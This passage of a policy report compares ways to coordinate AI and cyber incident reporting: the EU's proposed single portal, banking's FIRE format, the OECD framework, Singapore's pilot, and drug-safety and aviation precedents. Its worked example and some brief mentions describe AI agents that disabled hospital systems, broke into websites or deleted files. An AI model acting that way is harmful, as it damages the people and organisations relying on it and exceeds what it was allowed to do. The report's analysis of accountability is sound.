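DIGITALEUROPE opposes the change for a different reason. It regards 72 hours as the only fairly stable reference point in the system, and wants the deadlines in the other cybersecurity laws moved closer to it. It also wants the reporting period to start only when a company has confirmed an incident. That would reduce false alarms, but a company could delay its report by taking longer to investigate.

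The plan would make forms more similar by including a standard EU template for GDPR notices and templates for other laws, but it has no single form for all of them. DIGITALEUROPE wants one core form with a few optional fields for each law. It also wants a common reporting threshold based on NIS2's definition of a significant incident, with each law applying it in its own context.

### AI Act incidents are not covered

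The Commission's plan does not include serious incidents under the AI Act. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* describes AI incident reporting as "not yet included". Luxembourg's regulator, the ILR, reads the plan the same way in comments that the Council of the EU published in March in a second paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The ILR, which supervises parts of both NIS2 and the AI Act, asked for the AI Act to be added so that reporting would be consistent across the EU.

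DIGITALEUROPE has made the same request, arguing that incidents involving AI systems will have a clear security or safety dimension. It also calls for a common 72-hour limit, but a footnote excludes the AI Act's deadlines in Article 73, the duty for high-risk systems. The paper does not mention Article 55, the duty for frontier models, so it is unclear whether DIGITALEUROPE had those reports in mind.

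A portal would help more with Article 73 reports than with Article 55 reports, because Article 73 reports go to an authority in every member state where the incident occurred. If faulty recruitment software rejected applicants in six countries, one submission could replace six. Article 55 reports already go to a single EU body, the AI Office. The portal could automatically send any copies for national authorities, but it would need a clearer rule than the Act's for which authorities should receive them.

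The common reporting threshold that DIGITALEUROPE wants would suit the AI Act poorly. Biased recruitment software can infringe fundamental rights without disrupting anything, so a threshold designed for network failures might exclude it. A portal could accept AI reports without adopting that threshold.

Adding the AI Act would be cheap for ENISA, since the Commission estimates €500,000 for each additional law. But the timing is awkward because the Commission split its package in two. The half that amended the AI Act received the Council's final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The portal is in the other half, which is still under negotiation.

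### Costs and savings

The Commission expects the whole proposal to save at least €1 billion a year, plus a one-time €1 billion, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. These figures also cover changes to rules on data, privacy and cookies, so they are not an estimate for the portal alone.

The Commission's main argument for the portal is that it would save companies staff time. Companies complained that the people handling an emergency also had to spend time on reports. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) predicts that companies would need only a short training session and a small change to their procedures. It also argues that complicated rules contribute to underreporting, so a simpler process would give authorities more complete information.

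The Commission estimates that ENISA would need €6 million to develop the portal and eight full-time staff to maintain it. The development cost is 0.6% of the annual savings claimed for the package, so the portal would have to produce only a small share of those savings to pay for itself.

National portals could cost more in total than a single EU portal. The Commission estimates that a national portal covering only two or three laws would initially cost between €150,000 and €1.5 million, and possibly more if the system is complex. If all 27 member states built one, the initial total would be about €4 million to €40 million, and they would need 54 to 108 staff, or two to four per country. The Commission has an interest in making its own portal look cheaper, and the calculation ignores money that some states have already spent on national systems.

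### Objections from member states

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden rejected the central portal in a joint non-paper, an informal document that governments use to influence negotiations. The Dutch government also published it on its own website as Rijksoverheid's *Non paper*. The text, in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), makes three main arguments:

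- National cybersecurity response teams help victims as well as receiving reports. They know the local sectors, and companies have learned to trust them over many years.
- Most organisations operate in one or a few member states, so a portal for cross-border reporting would complicate the process for them without solving a problem they have.
- A central portal would concentrate information about weaknesses across 27 countries and make them all depend on one service.

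The six governments proposed a website run by ENISA instead. It would explain when, where and how to report an incident, and link to the right national authority. Visitors could use it anonymously, and it would not collect or store reports. Member states would remain the only recipients of notifications. The governments also wanted the EU to align deadlines, templates and definitions, which they considered necessary for real simplification.

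A website would help companies find out whom to notify, but they would still have to fill in each form. The six governments' point about the order of reforms is stronger, because a portal is most useful when several laws require the same information at the same time.

The Commission replied that the portal is only a channel and that companies could still contact national authorities directly. If the BSI received a report within seconds, the hospital in Leipzig could still ask it for help. The objection is stronger if the portal breaks down or sends a report to the wrong office. The ILR, which has experience with Luxembourg's reporting platform, advised ENISA to plan for misdirected reports.

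Luxembourg supported the portal on condition that it worked with the country's existing systems and let national authorities handle the reports. In *Digital Omnibus*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, strongly supports an interoperable portal. *Rethinking the Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, takes a position between the two camps and recommends a "technically minimalist" European contact point.

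Another criticism is that the portal would mainly benefit foreign companies. CENTR (2026), an association of organisations that run national internet domains such as .de, points out that EU cybersecurity and data laws mostly assign a company to the country where it is established. A European company therefore usually reports in one member state, even if it has customers in all of them, while a company from outside the EU may have to report in several. This weakens the argument that a central portal would help European business, but most companies that train frontier models are based outside the EU, so they could benefit.

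### The security of a central store

An incident report can describe how an attacker got in through a flaw that no one has fixed yet, so a collection of reports would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services. DIGITALEUROPE, which supports the portal, warns of this "honeypot" risk and wants more money for ENISA to protect the information. According to Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single-entry point for cyber incident reporting*, ENISA may have to keep reports if companies can retrieve them later, which is a likely cause of the risk.

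Separate national stores would limit the damage from any one breach, but they would not necessarily reduce the number of breaches. Suppose 27 national systems held equal numbers of reports and each had an independent 1% chance of being breached in a year. The chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.99^27, or about 24%, though a single breach would expose only about 4% of the reports. A central store with the same 1% chance would be breached far less often, but a breach could expose every report. The expected share of reports exposed in a year is 1% in both cases. A central store could be the better choice if ENISA protected it much better than the average country protected its own. Governments that fear a single catastrophic leak could still reasonably prefer separate stores.

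The Commission's main reply is that the portal does not need to store reports centrally. After the February workshop, it listed designs that would pass reports on without keeping them. Such a design would remove the largest target for attackers, although an intruder might still read new reports as they passed through.

Keeping reports in national systems makes them harder to share. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, asked how European supervisors and other countries would see a report if it stayed in a Luxembourg database. If ENISA retrieved the data for them, it would end up with a copy after all.

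If the portal kept reports of AI incidents, it could also check them for contradictions, for example by comparing a hospital's account of an outage with a developer's. It couldn't do this without stored reports, but it could still give both reports a common reference number, which would reveal very little if stolen. The Commission's slides mention case numbers, but only as numbers a national authority might assign after receiving a report.

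### Does one portal mean one report?

Lawyers disagree about how much work the portal would save. In *Digital Omnibus package*, Bird & Bird expect it to make compliance clearer and cheaper. Slaughter and May question whether companies would report only once, since the laws would still require different information at different times. Taylor Wessing point out that companies would still have to decide which laws apply and assess each threshold separately. Companies would also have to notify customers and affected individuals outside the portal. Financial firms have raised similar doubts, according to *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting*.

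The worked example supports the sceptics. With the portal, the Leipzig hospital could combine its data protection notice with its second report to the BSI, but the early warning and the final report would remain separate. It would make three submissions instead of four. But it would also have one login and one place to correct mistakes.

### The position in December 2026

The Council, which represents the member states, has moved away from the Commission's design. In June, more than a dozen states backed a compromise in which ENISA would have an information website and each country could set up its own reporting portal (Pisonero Hernández, *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*). The national portals would have to be able to exchange information. Estonia suggested developing common open-source software for them.

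On 21 October, the Council of the EU agreed a negotiating position that replaces the central portal with one national entry point in each member state and adds an EU information point (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). This is more than the website the six governments had asked for, because every country would need an entry point. The Council also wants provisions towards a harmonised framework for notification and for cross-border incidents (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

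The European Parliament had not agreed its position by early December. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, and members presented a first draft report on 13 July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). CENTR observed that month that the Parliament seemed inclined to keep the central portal. Most of the political controversy is about privacy. The campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy in its *Ranking*.

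Members of the Parliament then paused their negotiations. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, in *Digital Omnibus* on 7 December, attributed the pause to a split within the European People's Party, the largest group. The Parliament cannot start negotiating with the Council until it has agreed its own position.

A central portal is therefore unlikely to open before 2029, even if the Parliament secures one. If the regulation entered into force on 1 July 2027, companies would have to use the portal from 1 January 2029, or from 1 July 2029 with the full extension. By then, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would already apply.

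### What a hub would change for a frontier developer

As proposed, the portal would not affect a frontier developer's reports to the AI Office. It would matter only if the developer also had duties under a covered law, such as NIS2, which would apply if it maintained other organisations' networks. This table applies three arrangements to the worked example, assuming that companies combine reports wherever the deadlines allow.

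| Arrangement | Submissions if NIS2 does not cover the developer | Submissions if it does |
|---|---|---|
| No portal | 15 | 18 |
| The Commission's portal | 14 | 17 |
| The same portal with the AI Act added | 14 | 15 |

The AI Act makes a difference only in the last column. A developer covered by NIS2 would have to file three reports under that law and four with the AI Office. It could send the second NIS2 report with its first report to the AI Office on 3 March, and the final NIS2 report with the AI Office update on 31 March, reducing seven submissions to five. If NIS2 did not cover the developer, a portal would not reduce the number of submissions, because its four reports to the AI Office would all be due at different times.

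The Council's national portals could also save the Leipzig hospital one filing, since both of its reports go to German authorities. They would suit frontier models less well, because the AI Office is an EU body and the Council's design would need a way for national portals to send reports to it.

A central portal would help most when a developer owed the same notice in many countries, which could happen under the GDPR if the developer had no establishment in the EU. If such a developer used files on patients in 12 countries for its own purposes and those files were breached, one submission could replace 12. With national portals, the developer might still need to submit the notice through all 12, unless the cross-border provisions allowed one of them to forward it.

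The portal could also keep a company's figures consistent across authorities. If the Leipzig hospital found that 3,000 patients were affected instead of 2,500, it could correct its report once and the portal could send the new figure to both German authorities. But the portal would not resolve a disagreement between the hospital and the developer. The BSI also might not learn what the AI Office knew about the cause of the outage, because the portal would send each report only to the authorities legally entitled to it.

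The developer would still make the same five US filings under any of these designs. An EU regulation could allow the portal to send copies to California, New York and Illinois, but those states would have to change their laws before a copy could replace the developer's own report.

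## Shared forms and categories: banking's FIRE, the OECD framework and Singapore's pilot

A common form is a more modest way to coordinate reports than recognition or a portal. Each authority keeps its own reporting duty, deadline and inbox, but all of them request the same facts in the same words. Financial regulators have the most detailed example, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE). The OECD has designed a shorter form for AI incidents, and in October 2026 Singapore proposed a voluntary pilot that would start with shared categories.

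### How FIRE works

A bank that operates in ten countries may have to describe one failed payment system on ten different forms. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) says this happens because authorities developed their reporting rules independently. It spent 18 months working with financial firms to design FIRE, a shared reporting format, and published the final version in April 2025. FIRE covers cyberattacks and ordinary failures, such as a power cut at a data centre. The FSB (2025) expects it to reduce the burden on firms that report in several jurisdictions and to help authorities communicate with each other.

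FIRE defines 87 items of information, of which 39 are optional. The rest become compulsory in stages, as the firm learns more:

- An initial report has 19 compulsory items. Thirteen of them only identify the report, the firm, its contact person and the recipient. The others include a description and a severity rating.
- An intermediate report has 33, including the services affected, the number of customers affected and the action taken.
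- A final report has 48, including the cause and the lessons the firm has identified.

FIRE separates what happened from why it happened. Many existing forms mix the two, for example by listing phishing as a type of incident, when phishing is how an attacker got in and the incident may be a data breach. The distinction would have helped the Leipzig hospital in the worked example, which could have suspected an attack hours before it heard from the developer. On FIRE's form, the hospital could have recorded a business disruption and left the cause blank. That entry would still have been correct after the developer blamed its own agent.

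The format also records each time with its time zone, which would prevent confusion over the date of an event such as the Medicare breach.

A firm can address one FIRE report to several authorities, each of which can see who else received it. The report must be at the same stage, such as initial or final, for every recipient. A separate field lists authorities that received earlier reports on the same incident. If an authority forwards a report, it adds its own name and the new recipient's.

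The FSB also published a machine-readable version of FIRE, with a data model that defines each item precisely enough for software to process and a sample in XBRL, an open standard for digital business reporting. Software can then check a report before the firm sends it. It could, for example, reject a final report on an incident that is still open, or one that lists the incident as detected before it occurred. These checks catch contradictions within a report but don't compare reports from different firms.

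### Adoption and local additions

It is unclear whether any regulator has adopted FIRE in full. The FSB's decisions are not binding and it will not collect reports itself, so each authority decides how much of the format to use, if any. The FSB plans a workshop in 2027 to review firms' and authorities' experience with FIRE. It also suggests that a firm could use FIRE without any regulator's agreement, by recording each incident in that format and then translating the record for each authority. That could save the firm some work, but the authorities would still receive different forms.

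The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, warned in its comments on the draft (GFMA, 2024) that FIRE's benefits would disappear if authorities adopted it and then added their own fields. It also objected that 51 of the draft's 99 fields were optional. The FSB (2025) reports that it reduced the number of fields after the consultation. The net reduction seems to have come entirely from optional fields, since the number of non-optional fields stayed at 48.

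The FSB says an authority that aligns fully with FIRE should add no items from outside it. But the authority can make any optional item compulsory, so two regulators could both follow FIRE while one requires 48 items in a final report and the other more than 80. Any item that appears on both forms would still be worded the same way.

### The OECD's form for AI incidents

The OECD's framework is much shorter, and anyone can use it, including people harmed by an AI system. The OECD started with 88 criteria from four existing resources, including its own monitor of AI incidents and an independent database. It kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 others, for a total of 29. The co-chairs of the expert group that oversaw the work included officials from the European Commission and the US standards institute NIST.

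Only seven of the 29 are mandatory:

1. a title
2. a description of the incident
3. how the AI system is related to it
4. who is submitting the report, and their connection to the incident
5. supporting material
6. severity
7. the type of harm

The severity options range from "hazard" to "disaster". A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so the form can accept near misses, which the EU and most of the US state definitions leave out.

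The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the name of its developer are optional. This makes sense for a form open to the public, because a patient may not know which model a hospital's software runs on. But a regulator would find it hard to investigate a report without these facts or match it with another report. The OECD allows authorities to make more criteria mandatory, and an authority that supervises frontier developers would probably want to start with these four.

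The OECD argued in 2025 that countries should agree on a form before they set up reporting schemes, because changing the schemes later would be costly. Since then, reporting duties have taken effect in the EU and California, with different requirements for what a report must contain. The OECD's monitor has relied on news coverage, and the OECD planned to test its framework by letting outsiders submit reports to the monitor. It does not appear to have published any results. In February 2026 its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, named coordinated transparency and incident reporting as the most critical safety infrastructure to develop for frontier AI. The summary of his remarks in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* still describes the framework as "emerging".

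### Which facts a developer could enter once

The table compares the two formats with an initial report under the EU's Code of Practice and a report under the California, New York and Illinois laws. The last column shows whether one entry could serve every authority.

| Fact | FIRE | OECD framework | EU Code | US state laws | One entry for all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Time of occurrence, optional | Date of first known occurrence, optional | Start and end dates | Date | Not always, because the laws may treat different events as the incident |
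| What happened | Description | Description | Chain of events | Short description | Yes |
| Model involved | No specific field | Name and version, optional | Required | Not listed | Yes |
| Harm and victims | Parties affected and number of customers | Type of harm; number of people optional | Required | Not listed | Yes, if each figure has a date |
| How the model was involved | Cause | Link between the AI system and the incident | Description of the material that shows it | Not listed | Yes |
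| Response | Actions taken and planned | Actions taken, optional | Required | Not listed | Yes |
| Advice to authorities | No specific field | No specific field | Required, if the developer has any | Not listed | Yes, though only the EU requires it |
| Internal use of the model | No specific field | No specific field | Not listed | Required | Yes, though only the states require it |
| Why the law requires a report | Trigger, listed for each recipient | No specific field | Not listed | Required | No, because each law has its own test |
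| When the deadline started | Time of detection is closest | No specific field | Not listed | Not listed | No, because each law counts from its own starting point |

A developer that reported to the AI Office and the four state offices on separate forms would make 23 entries, seven for the AI Office and four for each state office. A common form could reduce this to nine, if one explanation of why the incident was reportable served all three states. Most of the reduction would come from merging the states' lists, which are identical. Combining their list with the EU's would remove only two more entries, the date and the description.

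In the worked example, the outages began two days before the death that arguably made them reportable in the states. A form with one date field would force the developer to choose between those dates. A form could instead ask for a short list of dated events, which could include when the developer learned of its model's involvement and when it learned of the death. Each authority could then work out its own deadline from the list.

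A shared form needs to ask for legal conclusions separately for each recipient. FIRE does this well by having a firm state which of each recipient's criteria the incident met. The OECD's severity field is riskier for a developer because one of its options, "serious incident", is also the EU's legal term. The OECD's underlying definition of an incident includes any injury, while the EU's definition requires serious harm to health. A developer that chose this option in a report to California might appear to have conceded that the incident also met the EU's threshold.

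A common form could also make some authorities' reports more work to complete. Adopting all 19 of FIRE's compulsory initial items would lengthen reports under the state laws, which require four facts. A short core form, with extra fields for authorities that need them, would avoid most of the added work.

Officials could probably introduce such a form without new legislation. California's law left the emergency office to set up its own reporting mechanism, and the Code of Practice lists what a report must contain without prescribing a layout. But recognition between the states would require their legislatures to act.

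### Singapore's proposed pilot

Governments had endorsed the idea of sharing incident reports before Singapore made its proposal. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, jointly issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It urges governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and strengthen transparency, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". The call does not define a serious incident or explain how the sharing would work. Neither the United States nor China was an original signatory.

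Singapore sought agreement on practical matters while leaving national laws alone. Three days after the call, its senior minister of state Tan Kiat How said that countries could find common ground on incident reporting without regulating AI in the same way (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made a more specific proposal, for a voluntary pilot, at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway on 28 October. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and the details to record. They would then explore secure ways to collect and exchange reports, and test the process before considering a wider framework. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that he wanted any exchange to respect security and commercial sensitivities.

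The reports would come from governments, businesses and other organisations that use AI. Wong argued that most safety information about frontier models comes from their developers, although users also encounter serious failures. He included near misses and compared the plan to how aviation learns from them. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) quotes him as wanting countries to build on existing efforts, so the OECD's categories would be an obvious starting point.

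Finland and Norway did not commit to the pilot. Their joint statement promised expert-level talks among interested countries on AI safety and security, but set no timetable and did not say the pilot would go ahead. On 9 November, governments and companies backed another statement, published in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). According to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026), the statement's supporters pledged to share warnings about serious incidents. It is unclear whether those warnings would use Singapore's categories.

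Reporting to the pilot would not replace any report required by law. If OpenAI had told the pilot about the Hugging Face breach, it would still have had to report it to the AI Office within five days under the Code. A hospital that reported a failed AI agent to the pilot would still have to notify cybersecurity and data protection authorities as usual. A user's report to the pilot could also start a legal deadline for a developer. The Code requires developers to search incident databases, and a developer's reporting period would begin if it found the report there and recognised its own model.

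Wei and Heim identify seven features of a reporting system. Wong's proposal specifies several of them, including the system's purpose, who would report and that reporting would be voluntary. It leaves open who would receive the reports, whether they could be anonymous and what would happen afterwards. Anonymity could matter a great deal to a company that does not want its customers to know that its software nearly caused an accident.

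Reports from users would also have missed some of the incidents of 2026, because neither Services Australia nor the State Department knew that an AI model had used its website. The pilot is better suited to failures that people see at work, such as an agent that deletes a company's files or nearly orders the wrong drug. The developer never hears about many of these failures, or hears about them through an ordinary customer complaint.

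### The same form with different thresholds and deadlines

The main objection to a common form is that it leaves thresholds and deadlines unchanged. Even if the EU and California had used identical forms in July, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach to California.

Suppose a developer has 20 incidents in a year, of which 12 meet the EU's definition and one meets California's. With a common form, officials could easily compare California's single report with the EU's report of the same incident, but the other 11 would still be missing from California's records. This difference in definitions could lead someone comparing annual totals to conclude wrongly that the developer's models were safer in California.

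Different deadlines would still produce different figures, too. In the worked example, New York and Illinois would still have a count of 4,000 patients and California one of 20,000. But the figures would no longer seem to contradict each other if the form also showed when the developer made each estimate and which places it covered. An official could then see that the later figure replaced the earlier one, and that Saxony's figure of 2,500 covered only Leipzig.

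A developer could remove this difference by sending one report to all four state offices on 10 March, if the offices agreed to accept a shared message, as FIRE allows. The total in the worked example would fall from 15 filings to 12. However, California would then receive the lower count, and its law would not require a correction. A common form that reduced filings this way would need to come with a duty to send updates to every recipient.

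Common forms can also make duplicate reports easier to find, but only if they contain facts that identify the incident. FIRE has fields for the firm's own incident number and the time of occurrence, but both are optional at every stage. The OECD's form has no incident number, and its date, country, system and developer fields are optional. Two authorities could therefore receive complete reports of the same incident and have only the description to match them by.

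Requiring an incident number would solve part of the problem with little extra work. In the worked example, the developer could put one number on all eight of its reports under the AI laws. If the states included a random version of that number in their annual summaries, readers could see that three entries concerned the same death, without learning the company's name.

The hospital's reports would still have a different number, because the hospital has its own system. The developer could share its number with the hospital during their call on 1 March, much as drug companies and regulators use case identifiers to track reports of side effects. Otherwise, officials would have to match the two accounts by date, place and model.

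Someone also has to look for the matching report, and FIRE makes this easier by listing the other authorities that a firm has notified. On 10 March, New York's office could learn from such a list that the AI Office had held a report for a week, and could ask the Commission or the developer for it. But FIRE doesn't require firms to list bodies outside finance until the final report, and the states never require a list. For AI incidents, the list would have to be in the first report. Some developers would dislike that, because a company that reported voluntarily to one government would have to tell every later recipient about it.

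## One report or one lead authority: how medicines and aviation do it

Drug companies and airlines had to deal with several governments at once long before AI developers did. In the EU, a drug company uses a common form to send one electronic report of a suspected side effect to a submission hub, and regulators share it. Aviation has long used a lead authority, with one country investigating an air accident on behalf of all the countries concerned.

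### One submission for all EU drug regulators

Drug companies report suspected side effects to EudraVigilance, a database that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs. EMA's *Preparing for the simplified reporting of suspected adverse reactions in the EU* calls it the single point of submission for companies. Before 22 November 2017, companies also had to send reports to national regulators. EMA now forwards cases to those regulators.

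EMA also makes each case available to the World Health Organization (WHO), a task that member states used to handle, according to GaBI Online's *EMA launches new EudraVigilance system for adverse reactions*. The WHO's database, VigiBase, held 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026, according to *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026).

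EudraVigilance, unlike the EU's proposed portal for cyber incidents, serves one body of law, so every recipient wants the same facts. The reports follow E2B(R3), a format from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards.

Each report has two numbers, one for the sender's copy and a worldwide identifier for the case. Both consist of a country code, the name of a company or regulator, and a report number. Under the ICH (2013) implementation guide, anyone who passes a report on adds their own sender's number but must never change the case identifier, so a regulator that receives the same report from two senders can recognise the copies. The format also has a field for other numbers used for the same case, and another for separate but related cases, such as those of a mother and her baby.

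### Following one case

Suppose a drug sold in the EU and the United States injures the liver of a woman in Lyon. The manufacturer's code is ALFA.

1. **Initial report.** Her doctor tells the company on 1 March. The company creates case FR-ALFA-1041 and has 15 days to submit it to EudraVigilance, because the injury is serious. EMA forwards it to the French regulator, ANSM, and makes it available to the WHO.
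2. **Correction.** On 20 March the company notices that it entered the woman's age as 43 instead of 34. It sends an amendment, a type of report that E2B(R3) added for minor corrections, according to ICON's *A Global Outlook* (2019). The worldwide identifier stays the same, so recipients update the case instead of counting a second patient.
3. **Copy by another route.** On 2 April the woman reports her illness directly to ANSM. Its staff do not connect her account with the company's report, so they create case FR-ANSM-2087 and send it to EudraVigilance.

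EudraVigilance now has two worldwide identifiers for one patient, because ANSM wrote a new report instead of forwarding the old one. EMA's software therefore can't use the identifiers to find the duplicate. It has to group reports by country, sex and age, then compare details such as the drugs and reactions. If the company had not corrected the woman's age, the software might have missed the duplicate.

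Under EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI Addendum I* (2017), a person must confirm each match between reports. EMA then creates a master case that lists the numbers of both original reports. Those reports stay in the database and can still receive updates, but analysts use only the master case. If the accounts conflict, staff should ask for clarification. If that fails, the written description must reflect both accounts. When staff cannot tell whether two reports concern the same patient, they treat the reports as separate cases.

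AI incidents would produce both kinds of duplicate. A shared incident number would link a developer's own filings, but it might not link them to the Leipzig hospital's reports in the worked example, which, like the patient's, come from a different witness.

Sidhu and colleagues propose that the body receiving an initial AI incident report should assign it an ID, which the company would use in follow-ups. That would let one authority link the follow-ups to the initial report, but if a company reported the same incident to five offices, it would receive five IDs. The medicines system avoids this because whoever creates the first electronic report chooses an identifier that every later recipient keeps.

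### How common duplicates remain

Estimates of duplication depend heavily on which reports researchers examine. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024) cites a rate of 2.5% for reports that reached VigiBase between 2000 and 2010, and 11% for cases from published literature, which many companies and regulators read. These figures cover only the half of the reports that had enough information to check.

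The rate can be much higher among reports about a single safety concern. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,297 reports from 12 safety reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Two reviewers, with another person settling disagreements, classified 901 reports (39%) as duplicates belonging to 237 sets. Keeping one report from each set would remove 664 reports (29%). The sample was not random, and the share of duplicates ranged from 0% to 94% between reviews, so neither percentage is an estimate for the whole database.

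Reports of the same case often disagreed about basic facts. Only 39 of the 237 sets, or 16%, matched on all seven facts that Janiczak and colleagues compared: age, sex, country, suspected drugs, other drugs, reactions, and whether the outcome was serious. The reactions matched in only 29% of sets. People can describe the same illness differently even when they share a format and a medical dictionary.

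Software finds many duplicates but still makes frequent mistakes. Barrett and colleagues at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which maintains VigiBase, tested a new method against the existing one. They gave each method random pairs of reports until it had flagged 100 pairs as duplicates, and a doctor on the team checked the results. For drugs, 54 of the new method's 100 pairs were real duplicates, compared with 41 for the existing method. For vaccines, 92 of the new method's 100 pairs were real duplicates.

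Barrett and colleagues also tested the new method on known duplicates, mostly from national regulators' lists. It found 40% to 86% of the drug duplicates, depending on the list, compared with 24% to 53% for the old method. It found 80% to 85% of the vaccine duplicates. VigiBase's reports lack some patient details that national regulators have, which makes matching harder.

Identifiers were of limited help in finding duplicates. Only about 65,000 pairs of reports in VigiBase had numbers that linked them. In a preliminary check, about a quarter of the pairs with matching numbers were not duplicates, partly because some organisations use plain numbers that another organisation may also have used.

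These errors can affect safety decisions. According to EMA's guideline, common statistical methods can flag a possible side effect after as few as three reports, so one or two duplicates could cause a false alarm. Authorities receive far fewer AI incident reports, so they could realistically match them by hand, but a single duplicate would also distort such a small total more.

### Separate reports outside the EU

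The single submission covers only the EU. A company that also sells the drug in the United States must still report the Lyon case to the FDA, although it can reuse most of the data and the worldwide identifier.

van Stekelenborg, Kara and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Case Safety Report Replication*, measured how many regulators receive each case. Seven drug companies supplied figures for 2018 to 2020, after the EU had merged its filings. They had sent about 2.5 million versions of case reports in 7.6 million submissions, an average of three regulators per version. Among the five companies that supplied a full breakdown, about 12% of versions went to ten or more regulators.

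By the sixth version of a case, about 30% of recipients at the median company had not received every version. Regulators have different rules about which updates they need. Similarly, in the worked example, New York and Illinois would not require the corrected patient count. Van Stekelenborg and colleagues conclude that databases soon no longer share a "canonical version" of a case. An industry group funded the study, which did not examine whether the missing updates contained anything important.

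One solution they suggest is a shared global system that stores each report once and controls who may read or change it. They acknowledge that this would take years to negotiate. A simpler option is to require companies to send every version to every regulator. That would increase the number of submissions but reduce differences between regulators' records.

### One investigation under Annex 13

Aviation's rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Suppose that an airliner built in France, registered in Ireland and flown by a Spanish airline crashes in Brazil, with 40 Japanese passengers on board. The investigation would go like this:

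1. Brazil notifies Ireland, Spain and France. For all but the smallest aircraft, it also notifies the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, as a table in CARC's *Guidance Material to JCAR Part 13*, from Jordan's aviation regulator, shows.
2. Brazil leads the investigation, because ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Article 26 of the convention gives this duty to the state where the accident happens. If the aircraft had crashed in international waters, Ireland would lead, according to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB).
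3. Ireland, Spain and France appoint representatives to take part. They can bring advisers, including engineers from the manufacturer.
4. Japan may appoint an expert because of its citizens on board. This expert can visit the scene, see the facts that Brazil releases and receive the final report, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.
5. Brazil produces a preliminary report within 30 days.
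6. Brazil sends a confidential draft of the final report to the participating states for comment. The airline receives it through Spain and the manufacturer through France.
7. Brazil publishes the final report, if possible within 12 months. If it takes longer, Brazil must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the crash, as the victims' families' federation ACVFFI (2025) notes.

The participating states do not have to agree with the final report. If France objects to part of the draft, Brazil must either amend it to reflect the objection or, if France wishes, append France's comments. Readers then have one account of the crash and can see where another state disagrees. A similar rule for AI incidents would let governments keep a joint record even when they disagree about the cause.

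States do not always follow these rules well. Ethiopia led the investigation into the March 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX but did not publish its final report until December 2022. The US National Transportation Safety Board then published its comments separately, objecting that Ethiopia had linked to an outdated version of them instead of appending the latest one.

Annex 13 also has a narrower purpose than AI reporting laws. Investigations under it are meant only to improve safety, while regulators and courts decide separately whether anyone broke the law, so an airline may still have to report to its own regulator. A lead authority on this model would spare governments from running parallel safety investigations, but a developer would still have a legal duty to report to each one.

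### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Both systems depend on conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks.

| Condition | Medicines | Aviation | Frontier AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed definitions | ICH defines side effects and what makes them serious | Annex 13 defines accidents and serious incidents | No. The EU and US state laws cover different events |
| An established treaty or body | A WHO programme since 1968 and ICH since 1990 | The Chicago Convention since 1944 | No. International frameworks are voluntary |
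| Many similar events | Millions of reports, often about the same drugs | Fewer events, but similar aircraft and operations | Not yet. The known incidents are few and varied |
| An identifiable product | Usually, though databases may code a drug differently | Yes, from the aircraft's registration | Sometimes. The developer may know which model was involved when the victim does not |
| Experienced investigators | Yes, at regulators and companies | Yes, at permanent agencies | Few, and no government has a permanent agency for these investigations |

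Few AI incidents are alike, which limits what governments can learn from comparing reports. McGregor (2020) observes in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that aviation accidents share a well-defined setting, while people can use AI anywhere. Lessons from an agent that broke into a website may not help much with a model that gives bad medical advice. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) add in *From Incidents to Insights* that AI incident databases lack specialist investigators like those in aviation. Governments could hire investigators before they agree on a treaty, but the investigators would need access to developers' logs and staff.

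Choosing a lead country would also be harder. An aircraft crashes in one place, but the agent in the worked example disabled hospitals in Germany and the United States at the same time. Aviation's rule would give both countries a claim to lead.

Governments could instead choose the developer's home country as the lead authority, much as the country of registration leads the investigation when an aircraft crashes in international waters. For most of the incidents in this report, that would be the United States. Its officials could reach the engineers and logs most easily, but they might want to protect an important American company. Other affected countries would need firm rights to see evidence and publish objections.

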